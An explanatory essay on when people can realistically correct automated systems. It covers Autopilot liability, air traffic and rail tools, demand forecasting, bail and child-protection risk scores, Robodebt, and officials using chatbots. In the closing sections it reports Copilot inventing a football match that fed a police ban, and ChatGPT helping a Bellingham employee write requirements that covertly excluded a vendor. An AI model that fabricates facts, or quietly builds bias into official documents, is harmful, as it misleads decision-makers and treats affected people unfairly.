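In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 100 km/h and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found the driver mostly at fault and Tesla 33% responsible. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (快科技, 2026), a Chinese article based on one by the American site Electrek.

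Tesla appealed the verdict. The victims' side argues that the jury had enough evidence to find that the car was defective and that the driver had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla blames the driver's recklessness and denies that any defect caused the crash. A manufacturers' association supports Tesla, arguing that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation, which would reduce them to about $129 million. The appeal was still pending on 9 November 2026, when *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported Tesla's request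 to set the verdict aside.

The jury's division of fault fits the evidence from Tempe, where the operator and the company both failed. People often blame the human closest to the crash, but a car's design can make a driver more likely to be careless. If the verdict stands, carmakers will have a stronger financial reason to check that drivers are watching.

### Minutes: air traffic control

Air traffic controllers also use software, but they usually have more time and more ways to check its output than drivers do. Each controller is responsible for keeping aircraft a minimum distance apart within a block of airspace called a sector. The software predicts where two aircraft might come too close and warns the controller.

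In their ethnographic study *Trustworthy AI* (2025), Procter and Rouncefield examined how British controllers decide when to believe such software. They observed two operations rooms and training sessions in simulators, held discussions of about an hour each with 12 controllers, and interviewed instructors at a training college.

One controller recalled a tool that flagged many possible conflicts, at least half of which were never real, so controllers had to learn to ignore the false ones. Another thought a tool was right about 90% of the time and knew the situations in which it had misled him before. Procter and Rouncefield call this knowledge of where a tool is strong and weak its "trust contours". Controllers learn them from experience and from colleagues on their watch, the group that works the same shifts.

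A controller can often check a doubtful warning quickly. The conflict detection software works from the instructions controllers have already given to pilots. If a controller intends to turn an aircraft in two minutes, the program may warn of a conflict that the turn will prevent. She then has good reason to disregard it, as long as she remembers to order the turn.

*Trust & Air Traffic Control* (2026), a second paper by the same researchers, describes how controllers judge each other and the institution as well as their tools. Controllers use shortcuts and leave some agreements about handing over aircraft unspoken when they know a colleague's style well. They are more formal and explicit with someone new, but can still work safely together because they trust the training and tests that everyone has to pass. They are similarly cautious with tools, learning which unusual cases to double-check,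 comparing one tool with another, and following a rule from their training never to rely on tools alone.

Researchers are developing AI agents that could recommend instructions to a controller, or run a sector while the controller supervises. Procter and Rouncefield would adapt the existing system of checks to include these agents rather than replace it. Controllers learn a tool's weak spots over years of use and share much of this knowledge informally. An agent that took over most of the work would weaken the habits that let people notice its mistakes. In the UK, controllers must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to keep their qualification. A controller who only watched an agent might meet this requirement and still lose the skill, so Procter and Rouncefield suggest rotating roles and continuing hands-on work.

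The studies show how careful professionals use imperfect software, but did not measure how often controllers wrongly dismissed a warning or accepted a bad prediction. Two operations rooms can't represent all air traffic control, and the tools in them are much simpler than the proposed agents. The research is also part of a project developing such agents with NATS, a British air traffic company, although the findings do little to promote them.

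### Trains that can wait

Rail dispatchers may likewise have only minutes to change other trains' speeds, routes or platforms when a train breaks down or runs late. They can usually stop a train while they decide what to do, but an air traffic controller can't stop an aircraft in flight. Separate signalling systems keep trains apart, so a poor rescheduling decision normally causes delays rather than a collision.

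Rail dispatching is difficult because one change affects many other trains. Suppose 40 passengers on a late train want to catch a connecting train that carries 200 people. Holding the connecting train for four minutes delays its passengers by a total of 800 minutes. If it leaves on time, the 40 people wait half an hour for the next one, a total of 1,200 minutes, so holding it seems better. But if holding it also delays a third train with 250 passengers by three minutes, the total delay from holding rises to 1,550 minutes, and the connecting train should leave on time. A dispatcher can easily overlook the third train, while software can calculate such effects across a whole region.

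Now suppose a station manager phones to say that the next train has no driver. If the train left on time, the 40 people would each have to wait an hour, or 2,400 minutes in total, so the dispatcher should override the program and hold it. She might also override the program because the passengers include schoolchildren late in the evening. That would be a value judgement, since the calculation counts every passenger's minute equally.

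Railways already use software for part of this work. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues) describes a Swiss system that monitors trains and offers alternative routes, and an automatic dispatching assistant at the German railway. Researchers are also training AI agents to reroute trains in a simulator.

Mussi and colleagues describe two ways to go further. In one, software detects problems and reschedules trains by itself, while supervisors review its performance and adjust its priorities. In the other, a dispatcher and an AI assistant propose solutions and check each other's. Supervisors in the first arrangement have time to make their decisions, such as whether the software should give freight trains more priority the following week. The second arrangement uses what the dispatcher knows on the day, but only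 if she has time to examine the proposals. The paper sets out designs and requirements but doesn't test which arrangement leads to fewer delays.

### Years: when the statistics should overrule the planners

Planners have years to question the demand forecast for a new railway or road, but finding out whether it was right also takes years. The forecast usually combines a computer model with people's assumptions about fares, house building and economic growth. People who want the project to go ahead have reason to prefer optimistic assumptions, and may have changed jobs by the time passenger numbers fall short of the forecast.

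In *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2005) compared forecasts with actual traffic for 27 rail and 183 road projects in 14 countries. Rail projects attracted 51.4% fewer passengers than forecast on average, which means the forecasts were about 106% too high. Nine out of ten rail forecasts were overestimates. Road traffic was 9.5% higher than forecast on average, but half of the road forecasts were off by more than 20%.

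The difference matters because a simple rule can correct errors that mostly go the same way. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues recommend reference class forecasting, in which planners choose a group of comparable past projects, work out how far each one's result differed from its forecast, and use the spread of those differences to adjust the new forecast. The method builds on work by Kahneman and the psychologist Amos Tversky, who found that people planning a project concentrate on its details and neglect how similar projects turned out.

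Suppose a city expects 20 million passengers a year on a new line. On ten comparable lines, actual demand divided by forecast demand was

0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.85 and 1.10

The midpoint of these ratios is 0.50, so the corrected forecast is 20 million × 0.50 = 10 million passengers. Eight of the ten lines reached at least 0.30 of their forecast, so a city that wants about an 80% chance of meeting its target should plan for 6 million. If the line needs 12 million passengers to justify its cost, it has to reach a ratio of 0.60. Only four of the ten did, so its chance of success is about 40%.

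In this case, planners should follow the rule unless a specific fact sets the project apart, such as passenger counts from a section that has already opened. The rule uses no information about the new line, but it is also unaffected by hopes that this one will be different. Enthusiasm for the route is not enough reason to depart from the rule, since the planners of the ten earlier lines were probably enthusiastic too.

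Planners can game this method by picking a flattering set of past projects, or by doubling their forecast if they know that someone will halve it. An independent body should therefore choose the comparison group. The correction is also of little use for roads, where forecasts err in both directions. It can give planners a realistic range without showing whether a particular forecast is too high or too low.

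Corrections can also go out of date. *The changing accuracy of traffic forecasts* (Hoque, Erhardt and colleagues, 2021) covers 1,291 road projects in the United States and Europe. Traffic was 6% lower than forecast on average, and forecasts were typically off by 17% in either direction. More recent forecasts were more accurate, but the average error had changed direction. Roads that opened between the 1980s and early 2000s carried more traffic than forecast, while newer ones carried less, partly because of high unemployment after the 2008 financial crisis.

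A planner who had raised a forecast of 100 vehicles by 9.5% to match the 2005 results would have predicted 109.5. If 94 came, the correction would have increased the error from 6 vehicles to 15.5. Planners therefore need to update a reference class regularly, just as they would a demand model when households change how they heat their homes. The newer study covers only roads, so it is not evidence that rail forecasts are no longer too high.

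### When an override is realistic

A person can correct a machine reliably only if she has time to act, information that doesn't come from the machine, and enough recent practice to do the job herself. Air traffic controllers usually have all three. A planner has plenty of time, but until she looks up how earlier projects turned out, most of her information comes from the forecast she is supposed to question. The operator in Tempe could have seen the pedestrian through the windscreen, but because she had looked away, she had only about a second to act.

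If one of these conditions is missing, requiring people to intervene does little to protect anyone. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 kilometres and its driver catches 95% of them. One mistake then goes uncorrected every 200,000 kilometres. If drivers relax and catch only 70%, one goes uncorrected about every 33,000 kilometres, even though neither the software nor the drivers' legal duty has changed. A company that relies on drivers to catch mistakes should therefore measure how many they catch. Mussi and colleagues note that laws increasingly require human oversight, but that it is still unclear how far people can provide it.

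Less automation may be safer. With automatic emergency braking, the person drives while software monitors the road and brakes only when a crash is close. This division of work is better because driving keeps the person involved, and software can monitor constantly without a lapse in attention. A planner can similarly make her own forecast and use a statistical check to flag it if it is far above what similar projects achieved.

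More automation can also be safer if the system is good enough to work without a supervisor. In the example above, a car with no driver to correct it would have to make fewer than one dangerous mistake every 33,000 kilometres to be safer than the car with relaxed drivers, and fewer than one every 200,000 kilometres to be safer than the car with attentive ones. Its maker would have to demonstrate this without relying on a driver to intervene.

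On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, so passengers cannot take over the steering. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit into how Tesla had certified that the cars meet federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Those standards mostly concern the vehicle and its equipment, so passing the audit would not show how often the software makes a dangerous mistake. Only a record of many kilometres driven without a supervisor, with every serious crash reported, could show that.

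## What do officials do with an algorithm's score about a person?

Officials who decide about bail, child protection and benefits often have an algorithm's score for the person concerned, but they seldom get the kind of feedback that teaches air traffic controllers when to trust their tools. For example, a judge who jails a defendant before trial may never learn whether she needed to.

### From a score to a decision

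Dozens of American jurisdictions give bail judges a score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It uses a defendant's age and eight facts about his criminal history, but not his race or gender. It rates from 1 to 6 the risk that he will miss a court date and the risk that he will be arrested again, and it flags a risk of violence. Each jurisdiction sets its own rules for turning these ratings into a recommendation, depending on its resources and how much risk it will tolerate. A defendant with the same ratings could therefore be recommended for release in one county and bail in another.

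In child protection, a score may help a hotline worker decide whether a report of neglect needs an investigation. In benefits offices, software picks out claims for staff to check, or calculates what someone owes.

Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triage Score* that a risk score estimates what will happen if an official does nothing, but she also needs to know what will happen if she steps in. Suppose one defendant has a 40% chance of being arrested again if released and a 38% chance if the judge sets cash bail, while for another the chances are 25% and 10%. The first has the higher score, but bail would reduce the chance of another arrest far more for the second. The researchers propose scores that account for both outcomes, as well as the harm of holding someone who would have stayed out of trouble anyway.

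The official's response matters as much as the score's accuracy. Suppose software flags 100 people from an ethnic minority and 100 from the majority for a fraud investigation, and is wrong about 40 in each group. If officials act on 80% of the minority flags and 60% of the majority flags, whether or not the flags are right, they will investigate 32 innocent people from the minority and 24 from the majority. An audit of the software's error rate among the people it flagged would show no difference between the groups.

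### Following the advice that fits a stereotype

Public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for officials' tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person. In 2023, they published three experiments from the Netherlands in which people received a prediction of how well a school teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it.

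| Experiment | Participants | More adherence to an algorithm than to a human expert? | More adherence when the advice matched a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 | No | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

To test for automation bias, the researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In all three experiments, people followed the algorithm no more than the expert. This result replicated well, but it concerns only the effect of the label, because participants who accepted both predictions too easily would have produced it too.

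The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference, so the bias seems to affect how people treat advice in general.

Selective adherence did not replicate among the civil servants in the third experiment. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which had broken shortly before, had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group of civil servants from before the scandal. The participants may also have differed from the public in other ways, or the earlier finding may have been partly due to chance. Agencies should check their own records for selective adherence, but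 these experiments don't establish how common it is.

### Kentucky: a rule that judges could set aside

In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment when they set bail. Release without a cash payment became the default for defendants rated low or moderate risk, but judges could override it. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that judges considerably changed the kind of bail they set, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only a little. That increase faded as judges returned to their old habits.

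According to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate among low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation. An official who had forecast the law's effect from the tool's recommendations alone, as simulations of bail algorithms do, would have been badly wrong.

Missed court dates and arrests before trial also rose in Kentucky, according to Stevenson. Releasing more people gives more of them the chance to miss court, so the increase doesn't show that the scores were inaccurate. Whether the extra releases were worth it is a value judgement, and some judges may have departed from the default because they weighed the trade-off differently from the legislature.

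The economist Alex Albright separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction. Between 2011 and 2013, Kentucky's judges received the same predictions of risk, but the recommendations attached to them changed. The judges' decisions changed too, so the recommendations had an effect of their own. One possible reason is that an official recommendation to release someone gives the judge some protection from blame if that person commits a crime, while a prediction alone might not.

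Interviews also suggest that judges use scores for more than informing their decisions. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2025) found that judges in four large American criminal courts used scores strategically to manage competing pressures from the institutions around them. If a judge has already decided to release a defendant and then cites his low score to defend the decision, court records will show that she followed the advice, even though it didn't affect her decision.

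### Wisconsin and Utah: showing the score at random

Researchers can test whether a score changes judges' decisions by providing it in some cases and withholding it in others. They did this in Dane County, Wisconsin, for 30 months between 2017 and 2019. A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, which made it effectively random whether a judge saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). A similar trial in four Utah counties covers 9,855 cases.

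The table compares judges' decisions with the tool's recommendation, which the researchers knew even when the judge did not. It covers 1,891 cases from the Wisconsin trial. For Utah, it includes only each person's first arrest during the study.

| | Wisconsin, score hidden | Wisconsin, score shown | Utah, score hidden | Utah, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |
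| Judge was more lenient | 21% | 17% | 5% | 6% |
| Judge was harsher | 9% | 7% | 53% | 46% |

In both states, seeing the score moved judges' decisions towards it by about 6 percentage points, but from opposite directions, because Wisconsin's judges were mostly more lenient than the tool and Utah's were much harsher. The share of Wisconsin defendants who had to post cash bail stayed at about 25% when judges saw the score. In Utah, the share released without cash bail rose from about 18% to 24%.

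Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, tested whether the Wisconsin decisions also became more accurate. They counted two kinds of mistake, which were releasing someone who then missed court or committed a crime, and requiring cash bail from someone who would have done neither if released without it. Nobody can observe the second kind directly. But because chance decided which judges saw the score, the two groups of defendants should contain about the same share of people who would cause trouble if released. That share cancels out when researchers compare the groups:

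change in mistakes = change in releases that went badly − change in releases that went well

Suppose judges release 750 of 1,000 defendants in each group. Without the score, 150 of those released miss court and 600 attend. With it, 135 miss court and 615 attend. The score reduces mistakes by 30, because judges release 15 fewer people who miss court and demand bail from 15 fewer people who would have attended. This is true whatever the remaining defendants would have done.

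In the real trial, judges agreed with the tool more often when they saw its score, but their rate of mistakes did not change. With fewer than 2,000 cases, the trial could have missed a small improvement. Its measure also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which a victim or a jailed defendant might dispute.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that the tool by itself would have made more mistakes than the judges in predicting missed court dates and violent crime, mainly by recommending cash bail for people who didn't need it. Replacing the judge with an LLM also gave worse results. In the New York simulation described earlier, by contrast, an algorithm chose better than judges did. That algorithm was built from far more information than the nine facts about a defendant that this tool used, so neither result shows whether bail algorithms in general outperform judges.

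The effect could also differ with other judges, so a county that adopts the PSA can't assume its judges will respond as Dane County's did. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Wisconsin data to simulate additional judges with various biases and examined how much they would change the measured effect of showing the score.

### Allegheny County: when the score was wrong

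Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving its child protection hotline workers a score in August 2016. The software estimated the chance that each child in a case would later be taken into care, and the chance that someone would report the family again. It showed the highest result for any child on a scale from 1 to 20. If the estimate for being taken into care was 18 or more, the screen labeled an investigation "mandatory", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without one.

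The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had seen scores that were too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared workers' decisions with both the original and corrected versions. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool arrived, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate.

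Workers used the tool to choose which calls to investigate. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it was introduced, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among calls whose correct score called for a mandatory investigation.

They also noticed many of the errors, especially scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, screeners had about 30% of cases investigated if the score was correct or too high, but almost 60% if it was too low. Their concern seems to have been justified, because the social workers who visited these families opened a case for more than half of those with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

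Workers were less successful at correcting for scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases that the screen marked as mandatory and 57% of those it marked by mistake. Some of the families marked by mistake may have needed a visit anyway, but this nine-point gap is much smaller than the gap for scores that were too low. Hotline workers may reasonably be more afraid of missing an abused child than of investigating a family unnecessarily.

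De-Arteaga and colleagues could test only errors caused by wrong input data. Workers could open the records the software should have used and see that a parent had a criminal record that the software had counted as zero. If the data had been right but the model's prediction wrong, workers would have had no such clue. Even the correct score is only a prediction, so a decision closer to it isn't necessarily better for the child. Most of the errors were also small, and the tool was fairly reliable despite the fault.

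### Two failures that were not just about trusting a screen

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used software to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. It divided a person's annual income from tax records by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight.

This method works only if someone earns the same amount all year. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000 in total, then loses her job and correctly reports no income for the 13 fortnights in which she receives benefits. Her average income over the year is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the program records A$1,000 of undeclared income for each fortnight on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200, it calculates a debt of 13 × (1,000 − 200) × 0.5 = A$5,200, even though she owes nothing.

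When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The software averaged people's income correctly, but the law based benefits on what they actually earned in each fortnight, so an average was not enough to prove a debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that government lawyers had warned about this in 2014, before the scheme began. Managers went ahead anyway, removed much of the checking that staff had done, and left it to recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years before. In many cases no clerk examined the debt before the letter went out, so clerks' tendency to trust the computer played little part.

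In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay ruinous sums. A risk model helped choose which claims staff should check, and having a nationality other than Dutch could raise a claim's score. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the staff who checked these claims were not told why the score was high. They therefore could not tell whether it was high for a bad reason, and may have treated the score itself as evidence.

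The authority's interpretation of the law, not the model, determined how much parents had to repay. Under that interpretation, a parent who could not account for part of the childcare costs had no right to any of the benefit. Parents who had received €10,000 and could not prove that they had paid a €300 contribution might have to return the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019. Without needing a risk model, investigators also put whole groups of parents under suspicion because they used the same childcare agency. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, the tax authority, parliament and the courts for the scandal, and the government resigned the following month.

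| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Averaged annual income and calculated debts | Ranked claims for checking, partly by nationality |
| Law | Required actual income for each fortnight | Courts allowed full repayment for partial errors |
| Management | Ignored legal warnings and cut human checks | Pursued groups of parents as suspected fraudsters |
| Staff | Often had no part in the decision before the letter went out | Checked flagged claims without knowing the reason for the flag |

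A more accurate risk model would not have stopped the Dutch authority from demanding €10,000 over a €300 discrepancy. Asking Australian staff to be more sceptical would have achieved little unless managers had also given them the time and authority to cancel debts.

### Why the studies disagree

In Skitka's flight simulator, students followed wrong advice even though they had the right information in front of them, while Allegheny's hotline workers rejected much of the wrong advice they received. De-Arteaga and colleagues think experience is part of the explanation, because the workers had learned to assess calls before the county introduced a score. Workers hired since then may not develop the same skill, and nobody has tested whether they catch as many errors.

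The workers also had to consider other information, whatever the software showed. They had talked to the caller and could look up the family's records, whereas a benefits officer who sees only a flag has nothing to compare it with. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the Allegheny tool did not explain its score. An explanation might have exposed the fault, but it might also have persuaded workers that they no longer needed to open the records.

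Officials can check a score against the case file only if their caseload leaves them time to read it. A worker with 40 cases in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. If reading a file properly takes 20 minutes, she can read at most 24 files and must decide the other 16 cases without doing so. If an agency introduces a score to save time and then raises caseloads, its workers may no longer have time for the checks it was relying on.

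The rules for overriding a score also differ. In Allegheny, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close a high-scoring case, but not to investigate a low-scoring one. This made it easier to correct scores that were too low than scores that were too high, and workers corrected the low ones more often. Requiring officials to give reasons can discourage careless overrides, but if only overrides need a reason, an overworked official will find it easier to agree with the score.

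Finally, the tasks differ. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where a gauge or a scan can show that the advice is wrong. Most research on algorithm aversion concerns predictions, where nobody can know the answer yet. A judge with a risk score is also making a prediction, so she can always find a reason to think that the defendant is an exception.

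### Judging the overrides

The case for letting officials depart from a score is that they often know things it leaves out. A hotline worker may learn that a child has already moved in with her grandmother, and a judge may hear that a defendant missed his last court date because he was in hospital. Officials with discretion can also catch a fault like Allegheny's before the software's owners do.

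The case against discretion is that two people with the same score and similar circumstances may be treated differently depending on who decides. Discretion can also be biased. Albright, cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, found that the gap in jail rates between Black and white defendants widened after Kentucky made its assessment mandatory. Judges followed the lenient recommendations more often in whiter counties and overrode them more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Stevenson found no effect on racial gaps after allowing for different trends across the state's regions, so how much the policy itself contributed remains in dispute. *Judging Risk* points out that American criminal justice lacks rules for how officials should use such scores and how higher courts should review that use.

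An agency can't settle this by counting overrides, since a rate of 30% could reflect good judgement or prejudice. Outcomes help, but they are easy to misread. These are the shares of Utah defendants arrested again within two years, in the cases where judges saw the score:

| | Tool recommended release | Tool recommended against release |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released without cash bail | 11.8% | 15.9% |
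| Judge did not | 14.8% | 23.9% |

Among people the tool recommended against releasing, those the judges released anyway were arrested less often than the rest. This suggests the judges overrode the tool well, but Imai and colleagues warn that such comparisons don't show what would have happened under the other decision. Someone in jail can't be arrested for a new crime outside, and someone who loses his job while in jail may be more likely to commit one later.

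A safer test compares the rearrest rate of people released against the tool's advice with the risk the tool estimated for them. Suppose a tool that is well calibrated for released defendants gives 100 of them an average risk of 30%, and judges release them against its advice. If only 18 are arrested again, the judges probably had information that the tool lacked. If 30 are, the judges had no better information and were willing to accept more risk. That may be a defensible value judgement, but the county should discuss it openly and not leave it to whichever judge is on duty.

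This comparison works only for lenient overrides, because researchers can't observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved on release. For harsh overrides, they can compare strict and lenient judges, as in the New York study, or show judges the score in randomly chosen cases, as in Wisconsin and Utah. Child protection agencies are in a better position, because they can track later reports and hospital visits for families they chose not to investigate.

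This only works if the agency keeps the right records. The official should record a provisional decision before she sees the score, and her reason if she then departs from the recommendation. The system should store the score exactly as she saw it, since De-Arteaga and colleagues could study the fault in Allegheny's scores only because they had both the displayed and the corrected versions. The agency can then check for selective adherence by comparing people from different groups who had the same score and recommendation. If officials override lenient advice more often for one group, and observable outcomes show no higher risk in that group, the agency has good reason to suspect that the overrides are doing harm.

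## Can an AI system recommend public policy?

A council that changes a bus route or a water fee affects many more people than a hotline worker who uses a risk score to decide about one family. Officials now use chatbots for policy work too. HeraldNet's *Everett officials, among others in WA, using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) describes thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs that reporters obtained from cities in Washington State. Most of the requests were routine, such as formatting a spreadsheet or softening an email, but staff also asked the chatbot to summarise legislation, comment on policy and condense large batches of public comments. Under state guidance, officials should label documents written with AI, but none of the records the reporters reviewed had such a label.

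### What a recommendation contains

Suppose a city is considering whether to turn one lane of a main road into a bus lane. A recommendation to do so rests on four kinds of claim:

| Part | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 22% of households near the road have no car | Census figures or a survey |
| Predictions | Bus journeys will take six minutes less | Results on similar roads, a trial, measurements afterwards |
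| Legal limits | The council must hold a public hearing first | The statute, a lawyer's opinion and, in a dispute, a court |
| Weights | Six minutes for bus passengers matter more than two minutes for drivers | Evidence can show who gains and loses, but not how much each should count |

Facts are the easiest to check. Predictions are harder, though the city can reduce the uncertainty by trying the lane for six months. Checking legal limits partly means looking up the rules, but lawyers may disagree about what a statute requires until a court decides.

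The weights given to competing goals are value judgements. A survey might find that 60% of residents prefer faster car journeys, but it can't show whether that preference should outweigh the needs of people who can't drive.

### Two transport plans

Suppose the city scores two transport plans from 0 to 100 on travel time saved and on access for people without cars. Plan A gets 80 for time and 30 for access, while plan B gets 50 and 70. If time has a weight of w and access has the remaining 1 − w, the totals are

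plan A = 80w + 30(1 − w) = 30 + 50w

plan B = 50w + 70(1 − w) = 70 − 20w

The totals are equal when 70w = 40, or w ≈ 0.57. Plan B wins below that weight and plan A wins above it.

| Weight on time | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50 | 62 |
| 0.57 | 58.5 | 58.6 |
| 0.7 | 65 | 56 |

A program that adds up scores this way and names one winner has used some value of w, even if nobody at the city chose it. A chatbot's reply that plan A is "the stronger option overall" doesn't state a weight, but it still puts time savings ahead of access.

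Better evidence can move the tipping point. If a new traffic study lowers plan A's time score from 80 to 70, its total becomes 30 + 40w, and it wins only when w is above 0.67. The study gives the city a better estimate of the time score, but it doesn't establish whether w should be above 0.67.

The scoring scale can matter as much as the weight. Suppose an analyst rescales the original scores so that the better plan gets 100 on each measure and the worse one gets 0. Plan A now has 100 for time and 0 for access, plan B has the reverse, and the tipping point falls to 0.5. With a weight of 0.55 on time, plan B wins by 59 to 57.5 on the old scale, but plan A wins by 55 to 45 on the new one. A council that had publicly agreed on a weight of 0.55 could therefore get either plan, depending on a choice of scale it never discussed.

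Adding up weighted scores is itself a choice. A compromise plan that scores 64 for time and 48 for access would not win at any weight. But a city that required at least 60 for time and 45 for access would pick it, because each of the other plans fails one of those minimums.

The system would be more useful if it recommended plan A when time savings get more than about 57% of the weight, and plan B otherwise. Like a set of near-optimal energy plans, a conditional recommendation leaves the choice to the council, and residents can see what it chose.

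People can also set the criteria to get the winner they want. KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to ‘exclude’ vendor from city contract* (2026) reports that an employee of Bellingham, Washington, asked ChatGPT for contract requirements that would favour one software company and exclude another without saying so. Some of the chatbot's text appeared word for word in the city's requirements. The favoured company won the five-year, $2.7 million contract, although it bid $1 million more than the excluded company, which came second.

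The city opened an investigation, and it is unclear whether the wording affected the result. The employee already had a favourite, so the bias didn't start with ChatGPT, but it turned a private preference into requirements that looked neutral. A committee that scored every bid honestly against those requirements could still have reached the result the employee wanted.

### A match that never took place

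A recommendation can fail because its facts are wrong, however it weighs competing goals. In October 2025, a safety group in Birmingham, England, barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa. It acted on advice from West Midlands Police, whose report mentioned a match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that had never taken place.

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told MPs that the force did not use AI and that the error came from a web search. In January 2026, he corrected this in a letter to the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee, saying the false match came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Within days the home secretary said she had lost confidence in him, and he retired.

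Anyone could have checked the match against a fixture list in a minute. A review by the chief inspector of constabulary, Andy Cooke, helps explain why nobody did. He found that the force had looked for evidence to support a ban, overstating the threat from the club's supporters and understating the threat to them. People are less likely to question an invented match when it supports a conclusion they already favour.

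The false match was only one item in the advice, so it would be wrong to say that Copilot caused the ban. But even a low error rate makes a mistake likely in a long document. If a report contains 50 factual claims and each has an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Someone has to check each claim that supports the decision, because a reader can correctly judge the report to be accurate overall and still miss the error.

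### Ordinances in Kingsland

In November 2026, the news site Transformer published an analysis of 1,974 ChatGPT sessions from the account of Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, which has about 20,000 residents. Spell gave the reporter, Steven Hsieh, the full history, which runs from November 2023 to September 2026. The early sessions were mostly corrections to emails. By the end, the chatbot had drafted several local laws.

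One of them concerned backflow, water that runs the wrong way into the public supply. In October 2025, Spell asked ChatGPT for an ordinance in a one-sentence prompt. According to Tom's Hardware's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*, ChatGPT then offered a fuller version, a resolution setting fees and a guide to carrying them out, and Spell accepted each offer with a "yes". The council approved the package almost unchanged two weeks later. The city's water superintendent had read the ordinance beforehand, but he didn't recognise a $50 inspection fee when Hsieh asked him about it. He said a $25 annual charge for registering each device was a mistake, because people were supposed to pay it once.

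Because of the mistake, the owner of one device would pay $250 over ten years instead of $25. The number doesn't look wrong, so only a reader who already knows the correct fee can notice the error.

A law on data centres had more serious problems. Spell gave ChatGPT a draft from DeKalb County, also in Georgia, and asked for a version for Kingsland. The council passed it 3–0 in March 2026. The ordinance referred to a heavy industrial zone that Kingsland's code reportedly doesn't have, and it let the city manager approve alternative cooling systems, a power that Kingsland usually gives to its council or planning commission. The council also held no public hearing, though the head of an environmental group said state law required one. Spell told Transformer that a hearing may not have been necessary, because the ordinance did not explicitly amend the zoning code. In May, the council repealed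 the ordinance and stopped accepting data centre applications for a year.

Spell disputes the idea that ChatGPT governs Kingsland. When Hsieh showed him that whole ordinances had come from the chatbot, he said it might look that way, but "every single ordinance does get human review." That may be true, since the superintendent read the backflow ordinance and the council voted on it. But according to AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), nobody told the council before its votes that AI had written the text, and the city has no documented policy on using AI. Council members might have read a chatbot's three-minute draft differently from one an official had written carefully.

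Copying another local government's law is fairly common and not careless in itself. The noise limits and cooling rule in the data centre ordinance came from DeKalb County's draft, so ChatGPT did not invent them. A small city with no data centre specialist may get a better starting point by copying than by writing its own law.

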